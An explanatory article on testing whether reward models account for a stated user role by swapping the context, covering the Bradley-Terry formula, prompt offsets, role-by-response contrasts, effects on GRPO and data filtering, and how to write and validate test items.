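# Testing whether reward models take account of roles by swapping the stated context

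## What the test asks of a reward model

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a score, ideally a higher one for a better response. Developers use these scores to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, because people could not grade every output that training produces.

Which response is better often depends on who will read it. A note that is clear to a specialist can be meaningless to a patient, and a version written for the patient can leave out what the specialist needs. Context-swap testing checks whether a reward model's scores reflect such differences. The tester takes one request and two responses, states a role (for example, that the user is a patient), and records both scores. The tester then changes only the role and scores the same responses again. Before any scoring, the tester must write down which response should score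 higher under each role.

### How a reward model comes by its scores

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual construction, in which engineers add a small layer that converts the network's internal state at the last token of the response into a single number. All the text up to that token can affect the number, including any instructions that precede the user's request.

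The training data are comparisons. People look at several responses to the same prompt and say which they prefer. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions, labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A ranking of four yields six pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. What connects scores to choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

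$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it, and $r$ is the score. Under the formula, the probability that a judge prefers the first response to the second is the logistic function of the first score minus the second. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, a lead of two gives 0.88, and a deficit of one gives 0.27. Training penalizes the network by the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the human choice. When the scores differ by two points, the penalty is about 0.13 if the response the human chose has the higher score and about 2.13 if it has the lower one.

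The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. This is why the InstructGPT team had to set the zero point themselves, shifting the scores until the labelers' sample answers averaged zero. A score of 3.2 therefore means little by itself, and a prompt can raise or lower the scores of all its responses together (a prompt offset) without changing their order.

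The two responses in a training pair share a prompt, including anything it states about roles. Training therefore pushes the network to use the role text only if the data contain pairs whose winner depends on it. If the plainer answer wins most comparisons regardless of who is asking, a reward model can fit the data well while ignoring the role. This is a realistic worry. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that in the one earlier dataset that attached contexts to preferences, the preferences with context correlated highly with those without it.

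Developers use the scores in several ways. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to training prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses and the system delivers the one with the highest score, without changing the weights. Rejection sampling selects responses in the same way and then trains the language model on them. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) study another use, filtering a dataset that spans many prompts. Prompt offsets do matter there, because the filter chooses among responses to different prompts.

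If a reward model ignores roles, best-of-N sampling would give a specialist the patient's leaflet, and reinforcement learning would train the language model to write patient leaflets for everyone.

Some reward models don't produce a score directly. *RRC* (2026), a paper on turning rankings into rewards, distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output a number, from generative ones, which write a judgment in ordinary language. Other developers train against rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, present rubrics as a way to address the opacity of a single number. A context swap works on any of these, as long as the output shows which of two responses is better.

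### Four kinds of role information

Role information here means text inside the messages about who the parties are. Engineers use the word "role" differently, for the tags that chat software puts around each message to mark where the text came from. These tags are usually "system", "user" or "assistant", and the software adds them before passing the whole conversation to the model as one long string.

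It comes in four kinds:

| Kind | Example | Where it usually appears |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's role | "You are an assistant in a hospital's cancer department." | System prompt |
| The user's role | "The user is an oncologist." | System prompt, or the user's own message ("I'm an oncologist") |
| The audience | "The patient's family will read this." | The user's request, or the system prompt if all outputs go to the same readers |
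| The relationship | "The user supervises your work and signs off on it." | System prompt |

The system prompt is a block of instructions placed before the conversation, usually by whoever deploys the AI. Lambert's example is a line telling the model it is a friendly chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate.

The user and the audience are often the same person, but an oncologist may ask for a letter that a patient will read. The patient's needs should then decide which draft is better, and a test that swapped only the user's role would measure something else. The user's relationship to the AI can also change while their profession stays the same. A physician can use an AI as a subordinate whose work needs checking or as a tutor, and a tutor's answer is poor if it leaves out the reasoning.

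The role is easier to swap when it is on a separate line in the system prompt. If it is part of the user's message, swapping it can easily change the wording of the request as well.

### A biopsy result for two readers

Suppose that someone attaches a pathology report and writes: "What does this prostate biopsy show?" There are two candidate responses.

P is in plain language and reads, "Two of the twelve tissue samples contain cancer. Most of it looks slow-growing, with a smaller part that looks more aggressive. None of the samples shows cancer growing along a nerve."

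T, in clinical shorthand: "Acinar adenocarcinoma, Gleason 3+4=7 (Grade Group 2), 2/12 cores. No PNI."

The system prompt contains either "The user is the patient" or "The user is the patient's oncologist." In both cases the user is also the reader. The reward model should score P higher than T when the user is the patient, and lower than T when the user is the oncologist. Two roles and two responses form a reversal pair when each role makes a different response the better one.

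Good evidence supports the patient's half of that expectation. In a university release quoted by Medical Economics (2025), Cathryn Lapedis of the University of Michigan said that pathologists write standard reports for surgeons, cancer doctors and other pathologists. She and her colleagues ran a randomized study in which 2,238 adults read prostate biopsy reports in different formats. Of those who read a standard academic report, 39 percent could correctly say whether it showed cancer. Mirza (2026), a pathologist, uses that figure in the essay *The Third Reader* to argue for reports that patients can follow. In *Forgotten clientele*, a systematic review, Steimetz, Mostafidi and colleagues (2024) also describe complex reports leaving patients confused and stressed.

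The case for giving the oncologist T is weaker. Oncologists plan treatment around the Gleason grade, which describes how abnormal the cancer looks under the microscope, and P only loosely paraphrases it. An oncologist could still read P without harm, but T is more precise and quicker to use.

What should happen when the prompt states no role at all? Pitis and colleagues offer a useful way to think about this. They treat a prompt as a partial description of what the user wants, and the ideal score as an average over the contexts that the prompt leaves open, weighted by how likely each one is. Say that P deserves a two-point lead with patients and a two-point deficit with oncologists, and that three quarters of the people who send this request are patients. The average is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1, so P should lead by one point. (Ordinary training on pairs does not compute exactly this average,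 as they note, so the arithmetic is an idealization.)

That is a sensible answer when no role is stated. A context swap shows whether the reward model still puts P one point ahead after the system prompt has identified the user as an oncologist. If it does, it is scoring for the average reader even though it has information about the actual one.

The same reasoning partly explains why human annotators agree with each other only about 65 percent of the time on two-way comparisons, a figure that Pitis and colleagues cite. Two annotators who picture different readers can pick different responses and both be right. Pitis and colleagues give the example of a medical question whose best answer may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They also built a dataset of more than 20,000 examples in which every preference reverses under an alternative context, which is the closest published precedent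 for the test described here. However, most of its contexts are criteria for judging a response ("considers the economic impact") or short scenarios about the person asking, rather than roles proper.

### Two tests that resemble this one

Much work on reward models edits the response and keeps the prompt fixed. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts with two responses that a reward model has ranked and proposes a feature that might explain the ranking. It adds the feature to the lower-scoring response and removes it from the higher-scoring one, then checks whether the lower score rises and the higher one falls. In the biopsy example, this method could show that a reward model favors plain language, but not whether that preference weakens when the reader is an oncologist, because the reader never changes.

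The other related test gives a language model a role and checks whether it behaves accordingly. It tests what a model writes, while a context swap tests how a reward model scores existing text, and the results can differ. Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, using psychological profiles of users instead of stated roles. Three language models wrote nearly the same reply whatever the profile. Reward models given one fixed response changed their scores with the profile, but some raised the score where others lowered it.

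Harry and colleagues count that movement in scores as a fault because they hold that identical text should get a consistent score. The disagreement between reward models is a bad sign, since scores that move in opposite directions cannot all reflect the same standard of quality. It is less clear that movement itself is a fault, because a reassuring reply may be worth more to a panicking student than to a confident one. The scores alone cannot show whether they should have moved.

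### Where the method comes from

Two older kinds of test differ in whether a change in the input ought to change the output. In an invariance test, the tester changes something irrelevant, and any change in the output counts as a failure. In a directional test, the tester changes something relevant and specifies in advance which way the output should change. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced both to language processing in *Beyond Accuracy*, as part of a method called CheckList. They adapted the two tests from metamorphic testing, which software engineers use when they don't know the correct output for an input but do know how two outputs should be related.

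Their examples come from software that rates the sentiment of tweets. Replacing one place name with another should not change the rating, and adding "You are lame." to a tweet addressed to an airline should not make the rating more positive. One commercial product failed 20.8 percent of the place-name tests and 34.6 percent of the tests that added a negative phrase. The approach suits reward models well because it doesn't require knowing the correct score for P, only that P should score higher than T when a patient is asking.

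Role tests need both pairs of contexts where the preferred response should change and pairs where it should not. Changing the patient's surname should not affect which explanation is better, so two contexts that differ only in the surname form an invariant pair. Whether a swap should change the preference depends on the roles, the request and the responses together. Changing the user from a patient to an oncologist reverses which explanation of the biopsy is better, but it should have no effect if the user wants to know which floor the clinic is on.

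Contrast sets, the second precursor, offer a stricter scoring method. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made small edits by hand to test items from ten datasets, usually changing the right answer. One of their items closely resembles a context swap. In the original, the argument that school uniforms emphasize social divisions counts against the claim that schools should require uniforms. The edited version changes the claim to one about banning uniforms, so the same argument counts in favor. Gardner and colleagues count a model as consistent only if it gets every item in such a set right. Performance fell by as much as 25 percent on some of the edited sets. They also advise writing the edits without looking at any model's answers, since items built around one model's mistakes are less informative about other models.

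The test's third source is research on discrimination. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines a decision about a person as fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different demographic group. In one of the paper's examples, an insurer charges more for red cars, and members of one race are more likely to drive red cars but no more likely to have accidents. Because the definition is causal, working out what a driver of another race would have paid requires changing the race and then letting the color of the car change with it.

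Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, reduced this to swapping words. A classifier of toxic comments gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2 percent, though the scores should have matched. They also noticed pairs whose scores should differ, such as "That's so gay" and "That's so straight", because only the first is a common insult. They called these asymmetric counterfactuals and tried to exclude them from their fairness measure, whereas a directional role test uses such pairs deliberately.

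Role tests are limited because they change the text that describes the user rather than the actual user. An actual oncologist would probably word the request differently from a patient, attach other documents and mention other facts. Replacing one line of the system prompt keeps all of that fixed, so a context swap isolates the effect of the stated role but leaves out every other clue a real conversation would give about who is asking.

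## Why two responses and two roles are needed

The quickest check on whether a reward model uses a role would be to score one response under two roles, but this can't show whether the role changes which response scores higher. Suppose T, the biopsy answer in clinical shorthand, scores 1.4 when the user is a patient and 2.3 when the user is an oncologist. The model would seem to pass a test that used only T, because shorthand should be more useful to an oncologist. But if the same change raises the score of P, the plain-language answer, from 2.1 to 3.0, both scores have risen by 0.9 and P still leads by 0.7. A system that delivers the higher-scoring response would send the oncologist the plain-language answer, just as if the role had no effect.

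Scoring two responses under a single role isn't enough either. If T scores higher than P for an oncologist, the reward model may be using the role, or it may favor shorthand whoever is asking. Scoring the same pair for a patient distinguishes between these explanations.

### What training on comparisons leaves open

The rise of 0.9 is a prompt offset, and training on comparisons does not determine its size. To see why, let $x$ be the whole prompt, including the role, and let $c(x)$ be any quantity that depends on the prompt alone. Define a new reward model

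$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).$$

For any two responses to the same prompt,

$$r'(x,y_1) - r'(x,y_2) = r(x,y_1) + c(x) - r(x,y_2) - c(x) = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2).$$

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only this difference, so the two reward models assign the same probability to every human choice and have the same training loss. The offset could be 5 for one prompt and −40 for another, and comparing responses to the same prompt would not reveal it. Changing the role changes $x$, so the patient prompt and the oncologist prompt can have different offsets.

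*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train language models on comparisons without a separate reward model, treats two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by such a function of the prompt. Equivalent functions also lead to the same best policy in the usual form of reinforcement learning, which maximizes the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The reason is visible in the formula for that policy, which appears in Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*:

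$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model's probability of writing the response, $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding $c(x)$ to every score multiplies both the exponential and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\beta}$, so the factor cancels.

Every trained reward model has some offset for each prompt, even though the comparisons didn't set it. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that different reward models tend to end up with different offsets, which makes statistics on their pooled scores meaningless. In the study of psychological user profiles described earlier, some reward models raised a fixed response's score where others lowered it. If those models learned from comparisons,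 differing offsets could produce that pattern even if the models agreed on which response is better.

Offsets can apparently be large. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64 percent of the variation in six reward models' scores, on a set of responses where they accounted for almost none of the variation in human ratings. Some of this is not offset, since scores still clustered by original prompt when the same generic instruction replaced every prompt, but a single response's score clearly reflects a good deal besides its quality.

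### The role-by-response contrast

The remedy is to subtract twice. The margin is P's score minus T's under one role. The role-by-response contrast is the margin under the patient role minus the margin under the oncologist role:

$$\Delta = \big[r(x_{\text{pat}},P) - r(x_{\text{pat}},T)\big] - \big[r(x_{\text{onc}},P) - r(x_{\text{onc}},T)\big]$$

Any offset $c(x_{\text{pat}})$ appears twice in the first bracket with opposite signs, and $c(x_{\text{onc}})$ does the same in the second. Both vanish, whatever their values. A positive contrast means that P has a bigger lead with the patient than with the oncologist, which is the expected direction. (Economists use the same calculation under the name "difference in differences".)

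Four invented cases show what the contrast can and can't distinguish. In each case, P scores 2.1 and T scores 1.4 for the patient, a margin of 0.7. The cases differ only in the scores for the oncologist.

| Case | P for oncologist | T for oncologist | Change in T | Margin for oncologist | Contrast | Higher for oncologist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset only | 3.0 | 2.3 | +0.9 | 0.7 | 0 | P |
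| Smaller lead | 2.0 | 1.8 | +0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | P |
| Reversal | 1.2 | 1.9 | +0.5 | −0.7 | 1.4 | T |
| Stretch | 4.2 | 2.8 | +1.4 | 1.4 | −0.7 | P |

A tester who looked only at T would misjudge these cases. T's score rises in all of them, and it rises more in the offset-only case, where the role doesn't affect the preference, than in the reversal. If both of the oncologist's scores in the reversal were one point lower, T would score 0.9, below its score for the patient. But the reward model would still prefer T for the oncologist and P for the patient, and the contrast would still be 1.4.

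In the smaller-lead case, the role moves the preference in the right direction but not far enough to reverse it. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that a judge prefers P falls from 67 percent for the patient to 55 percent for the oncologist. Choosing the higher-scoring response would still give the oncologist P, so the case fails a test that requires a reversal. Unlike in the offset-only case, though, the role text does influence the comparison, so a repair might only need to strengthen that influence.

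The reversal takes the probability from 67 percent to 33 percent, or from odds of two to one in favor of P to two to one against. The contrast is the change in the natural logarithm of those odds, so a contrast of 1.4 means that the odds change by a factor of $e^{1.4}$, or about 4.

The stretch case is the hardest to interpret. The oncologist role doubles both scores, which doubles the margin and gives a contrast of −0.7, but the ranking stays the same. Comparisons constrain the size of the margin, unlike the offset, because a bigger margin corresponds to a higher predicted rate of agreement among judges. A stretch is therefore a real change in the reward model's output, though it doesn't change what the model favors.

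A role can also shrink the margin between responses, which makes the contrast positive and looks like success. In the smaller-lead case, the oncologist prompt could have multiplied every gap between responses by two sevenths, perhaps because the reward model gives flatter scores whenever the system prompt is unusual, regardless of what oncologists need. Two responses can't show whether this happened. A reversal is safer evidence, because multiplying 0.7 by a positive number can't make it negative. A tester should therefore report how often preferences reverse as well as the average contrast.

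The cancellation removes only an amount that is the same for every response to the prompt, and Wang and colleagues argue that real reward models also learn biases that vary between responses. Training responses to a given prompt often share a format, so a reward model can learn a bonus for that combination of prompt and format. Comparing those responses doesn't reveal the bonus, because both receive it. The bonus affects the ranking only when a response has a different format. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model scored a technology article (−3.01) slightly above an actual advertisement (−3.15). A reward model they trained with a correction for this bias ranked the advertisement first, with −4.19 against −5.76 for the article.

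The same could happen with roles. If nearly all the training answers to oncologists were in shorthand, the comparisons would constrain a bonus for shorthand under that role no more than they constrain $c(x)$. The bonus would raise T but not P, so it would change the contrast. The reward model would then reverse its preference because of an association that no human comparison had tested.

### More than two responses

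With several roles and several responses, the scores form a grid with a row for each role and a column for each response. Each entry splits into four parts:

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + g_{ij}$$

The first term, $\mu$, is the average of the whole grid. The role effect $a_i$ is the average for role $i$ minus $\mu$, and the response effect $b_j$ is the average for response $j$ minus $\mu$. The remainder is the interaction $g_{ij}$, the extra credit or penalty that response $j$ gets under role $i$ in particular.

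In the offset-only case, the average is 2.2. The role effects are −0.45 for the patient and +0.45 for the oncologist, the response effects are +0.35 for P and −0.35 for T, and the interaction is zero. In the reversal, the average is 1.65, the role effects are only ±0.10, and the response effects are zero, since neither response is better on average. The interaction is +0.35 where the response suits the reader and −0.35 where it doesn't. The contrast adds the sizes of these four interaction terms, which gives 1.4.

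An offset changes only the average and the role effects, not the interaction, where any role-dependent preference must appear. A grid of $k$ roles and $n$ responses has $(k-1)(n-1)$ independent interaction contrasts, so two roles and two responses give one, and two roles and five responses give four.

Extra responses also help to identify a stretch. Take a third answer to the biopsy question, W, which reads "None of the samples contains cancer." It is false, and it should lose under both roles. Suppose W scores −0.7 for the patient. The smaller-lead case could then turn out in either of these ways:

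| | P | T | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | 2.1 | 1.4 | −0.7 |
| Oncologist, if all gaps shrink | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Oncologist, if only T gains | 2.0 | 1.8 | −0.8 |

If all the gaps shrink, the false answer (W) has also moved much closer to the correct ones, so the role has only reduced the differences between scores. But if W stays 2.8 points behind P, T has gained half a point on both P and W, as it should when the reader is an oncologist.

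This is easy to check on a plot with each response's score for the patient on the horizontal axis and its score for the oncologist on the vertical axis. A pure offset puts the points on a line with a slope of 1, and stretching or shrinking the scores gives a line with some other positive slope. Responses that the role specifically favors or penalizes lie off the line. Two points always lie on a line, which is why the smaller-lead case was ambiguous.

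### Which uses of the scores an offset affects

Whether an offset matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Best-of-N sampling compares responses to one prompt, so neither an offset nor a stretch can change which response it selects. In reinforcement learning, the effect depends on how the method processes the scores.

One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the language model write a group of responses to each prompt. It then converts each score $r_i$ into an advantage:

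$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\text{SD}}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the group's mean score and SD is the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Subtracting the mean removes any offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any stretch. Vojnovic and Yun show that in a group of two, the advantages are +1 and −1 unless the scores tie. If P and T made up the whole group, GRPO would therefore treat the oncologist the same as the patient in every case except the reversal.

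Larger groups of responses retain more information. With P, T and W in the group, the patient's advantages are 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37. The oncologist's are the same if all the reward gaps shrink by the same factor. If only T's reward rises, they become 0.78, 0.63 and −1.41, so training encourages T more and P less, even though P still ranks first. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, a study of demographic wording. They note that GRPO cancels a shift common to all responses, but not a preference among them.

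Some developers leave out the division. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives different questions unequal weight, and the variant known as Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean and stops there. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that this is the same, up to a constant factor, as comparing each response with the average of the others in its group. An offset still cancels, but a stretch does not. In the stretch case, P and T would have advantages of ±0.35 for the patient and ±0.70 for the oncologist, so each oncologist prompt would push the language model toward P twice as hard. (Most of their paper concerns rewards that are simply right or wrong, and its formulas for the size of the update don't carry over to reward model scores.)

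| Use of the scores | Does an offset matter? | Does a stretch matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N for one prompt | No | No |
| GRPO | No | No |
| GRPO without the division | No | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, at its optimum | No | Yes |
| Accepting every response above a fixed score | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping the top share of responses to many prompts | Yes | Yes |

The row on the drift penalty follows from the formula for the best policy. If the starting model is equally likely to write P and T and $\beta$ is 1, a margin of 0.7 makes P about twice as likely as T, and a margin of 1.4 makes it about four times as likely. The qualifier "at its optimum" is needed because an offset can still add noise during training. Wang and colleagues estimate the offset from the last token of the prompt and subtract it before training, and they list lower variance as one of the benefits.

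An offset can do harm when a developer filters responses with a fixed cutoff. If the developer keeps every response that scores at least 2.2, then in the offset-only case they discard both answers for the patient and keep both for the oncologist. The resulting dataset would be full of conversations with oncologists, even though the reward model ranks the answers identically for both readers.

### What happens when the offset goes

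Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the effect of subtracting each prompt's average score before choosing data. They used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. They took 378 prompts with four responses each and had six open reward models score all 1,512 responses. For each reward model, they kept the top 30 percent (454 responses) and calculated the average human rating of those responses.

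Two small language models then wrote twelve new responses to each prompt, and the researchers centered the scores of the original four responses by subtracting the average score of those twelve. This removes any offset without changing the order of the four responses.

Centering made the selections worse for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Responses selected by raw score had average ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice and 3.73 for a perfect one. Centering replaced 23 to 50 percent of each selection. The responses it added had average ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those it removed. On a separate set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, centering lowered the share of selected responses that followed the instructions by 6 to 11 percentage points. The result was weaker on news summaries, where centering made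 the selections worse for five of the six models, and one of those losses was too small to distinguish from zero.

This is puzzling at first, because training on comparisons was supposed to leave the overall level of a prompt's scores unconstrained. Three of the six models were trained on human ratings, which do constrain it. But the three trained on comparisons lost 0.15 to 0.33 points, at least as much as the others. Across prompts, the models' average scores also correlated with the average human ratings (0.40 to 0.58).

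The likely explanation is that a network uses the same weights for every prompt. If it learns from comparisons that clear and accurate answers win, it will tend to give high scores to all four responses when all four are clear and accurate. Centering removes that information along with the arbitrary part. The derivation proves only that comparisons don't force the level to mean anything, so the level may still carry information.

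It is uncertain how much the loss matters in practice. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained a small language model on data filtered each way, they detected no difference between the results. But the two AI judges often gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of the answers changed, so the comparison didn't establish that the filters were equally good. The prompts in these experiments also differed in their requests rather than in a stated role, and the offset for a role may carry less useful information than the offset for a request.

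A good contrast in a context-swap test does not show that a reward model is suitable for filtering data. The model could rank P and T perfectly for both readers and still score one role's conversations so high that the filter keeps few of the other's.

### When one response is informative

A single-response swap is meaningful when training has tied scores to a common scale. Some developers train reward models to reproduce absolute ratings, with a penalty equal to the squared difference between the score and the rating. If a reward model already matches the ratings exactly, adding an offset $c(x)$ raises the penalty by $c(x)^2$, so training pushes the offset toward zero. Suppose raters rate T at 1 out of 4 for a patient and 3 out of 4 for an oncologist. A reward model trained on such ratings should score T about two points higher after the swap from patient to oncologist, and the tester can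 check that without scoring P. This test requires that the raters knew the role and applied the same standard to both readers.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski isolated the effect of this kind of training. They trained otherwise identical reward models on HelpSteer ratings in three ways: with each prompt's correct average rating as part of the target, with the averages shuffled among prompts, and with no target for the average. At the larger of two model sizes, training on the correct averages improved the selected responses by 0.11 points compared with shuffled averages and by 0.12 compared with no target for the average. Yet the version with no such target was slightly better at ranking two responses to the same prompt, with 76.1 percent accuracy against 75.3. Accuracy about the level of scores is therefore partly separate from accuracy about their order, and a single-response swap depends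 on the level.

Even then, a scale may not carry over from one dataset to another. A cutoff that kept 30 percent of one half of the HelpSteer prompts kept 26 to 35 percent of the other half. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, it kept 46 to 60 percent for five of the six released models, including all three that had learned from ratings. Some of that increase may reflect real differences between the responses, which came from different sources in the two datasets.

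Comparisons can also fix the level if they span different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not restrict comparisons to two responses to the same prompt. An annotator could judge whether T serves an oncologist better than it serves a patient. The score difference would then contain $c(x_{\text{onc}}) - c(x_{\text{pat}})$, and training would penalize a wrong value of that term. With enough such comparisons linking the prompts, only one constant shared by all of them would remain undetermined, and it would cancel in a single-response swap.

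The tester can sometimes use the scores without interpreting them. For example, if a deployed system blocks every response that scores below 2, rescoring T under each role shows which roles would receive it, even if the difference in scores comes from an arbitrary offset.

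## Writing the roles, the responses and the expected answer

A contrast of 1.4 is evidence about roles only if patients should get P, oncologists should get T, and neither response is worse regardless of role. The contrast can be calculated even when these conditions fail, so most of the work in a context-swap test goes into writing the items.

### Building one item

The best answer to the request must depend on something the request leaves out. The economist Amartya Sen called a value judgment "basic" if it is meant to apply in all conceivable circumstances. Pitis and colleagues argue that many comparisons between chatbot answers, perhaps most, are not basic in this sense, because some further fact would reverse them. "What is 17 times 6?" is unsuitable because 102 is a better answer than 112 whatever the role.

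Suppose that someone at work asks, "What does 'disk quota exceeded' mean?" Two competent responses might be:

- A: "You've used up your storage space. Delete files you don't need, or ask IT for more."
- B: "The account has reached its storage limit. Check its usage with the quota command, then raise the limit with edquota or clear out old files."

The roles are "The user is an office employee" and "The user is the system administrator." An employee can't use edquota because it requires administrator rights, and advice to ask IT doesn't help the administrator.

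Both responses must be good enough that a sensible person might have given them. If B named the wrong command, a reward model could rightly prefer A under both roles, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the model ignores the role. The difference between the responses should also vary from item to item. The specialist's answer is the shorter one in the biopsy item and the longer one here. If it were always shorter, a reward model that had only learned to associate specialists with short answers would pass the whole test.

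The two role texts should differ in as few words as possible. If one of them described "an oncologist who hates wasting time", a preference for T might come from the last four words. This is harder than it sounds. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests chatbots that remember users' preferences, not reward models, but its items are built in much the same way. In one item, a user who the chatbot knows likes painfully hot food asks, "What should I order?" In one situation, nobody is sharing the user's bowl. In the other, the user is sharing it with someone who has been hiccuping after the table sauce. The request and the four candidate replies stay the same. But the second situation adds both that someone else will eat the food and that this person seems to struggle with spice, so a switch to the mild soup doesn't show which fact mattered. Of the 1,227 pairs of situations, 296 change who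 will benefit from the answer and 54 change a role. The others vary such things as time, money and physical state.

When recording the expected winners before scoring, the tester should note the reason for each, such as "only an administrator can raise the limit". A reason takes a few seconds to write and helps when someone disputes the result.

Sometimes a rule can supply the expected answer. In an experiment from *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026), the context is a list of earlier preferences instead of a role. Reversing those preferences while keeping all the responses the same should reverse the reward model's choice between two new responses. The dataset's rules determine which response each list favors, and the experiment leaves out any list that doesn't clearly favor one. Nobody has such rules for oncologists and office employees, so a test of roles has to rely on human judgment.

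### Checking the expected answer

The people who check an item should see the request, one role and the two responses in random order. They shouldn't see the intended answer. Ideally they shouldn't see the other role either, because the swap would reveal what the tester is looking for.

Suppose five raters judge each role, and the tester keeps an item only if at least four of them pick the expected response under each role. Raters who guessed would reach four out of five 19 percent of the time for one role, but only 3.5 percent of the time for both.

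Lu and colleagues ran a check of this kind on 200 of their pairs, with two annotators who saw neither the original labels nor each other's answers. Both annotators agreed that the right behavior differed between the two situations in 98 percent of the pairs, but they both confirmed the direction that the test's writers had intended in only 90 percent. In 16 pairs they agreed on the opposite direction. All 16 were among the 107 pairs whose situations the writers had revised shortly before the check. The annotators confirmed the original direction in all 93 pairs that the writers had not revised. Apparently an edit meant to improve the wording can reverse the expected answer, so the direction needs checking again after every edit.

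The same annotators also marked which of the four replies were acceptable. They agreed 99 percent of the time on whether the stored preference applied to a situation, but chose exactly the same set of acceptable replies in only 62 percent of situations. Both accepted the reply that followed the preference in 78.5 percent of the situations written to favor it. People can agree about what a situation calls for and still disagree about whether a particular text provides it. Raters therefore have to compare P with T, not just say whether oncologists prefer technical language.

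Raw agreement can mislead when nearly every answer is the same. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, given how often each annotator uses each label. Lu and colleagues had two annotators judge whether the request was natural and answerable in each of 400 situations. One said yes to 397 and the other to 394, and they agreed 97.75 percent of the time. Chance alone would give 97.77 percent, so kappa is −0.01. The annotators never rejected the same request, which the high agreement rate doesn't show. A reversal pair largely avoids this problem because each response is the expected winner half the time. Chance agreement is then about 50 percent, so an observed rate of 95 percent gives a kappa of 0.9.

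### The Reasonable Preference Reversal datasets

The best example to follow when writing these items is the Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) dataset by Pitis and colleagues. They took prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and dropped those with an explicitly correct answer, which left 42,000. GPT-4 Turbo wrote nearly all of the RPR dataset. For each prompt, it wrote two criteria and two responses, with each criterion clearly favoring a different response. Its instructions required both responses to be high quality and both criteria to be ones a fair number of reasonable people would adopt.

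The instructions also ruled out opposite criteria. If one criterion was about brevity, the other could not be about detail and had to come from an unrelated category. This gives each response its own merit, whereas opposite criteria would place both responses on a single scale.

GPT-4 Turbo then reviewed its own proposals, under instructions to expect most of them to fail and to reject any doubtful ones. About 32,000 pairs survived. It next wrote a scenario of at most 100 words for each criterion, describing a situation in which someone would care about that criterion. After another round of filtering, 10,167 pairs remained for training and 1,000 for testing. Each pair supplies two examples, one for each context, so the total is more than 20,000. Every example has two versions, one with the criterion as its context and one with the scenario.

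In their sample item, the prompt is a request for a five-paragraph essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers vitamin C and the pizza's invention in Canada in the 1960s. It fits the criterion of verified nutritional facts and historical data, and the scenario of a high school student writing for a nutrition class. The other response covers sales and supply chains. It fits the criterion of economic impact, and the scenario of a high school student preparing for a business studies competition.

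The expected answer clearly reverses when the context is swapped, but both responses have a flaw. The user wanted a five-paragraph essay, and each response is a single paragraph announcing what "this essay" will examine. The comparison is still valid because both fall short in the same way. However, the item passed a filter designed to reject doubtful items, and a human editor would probably have caught the problem.

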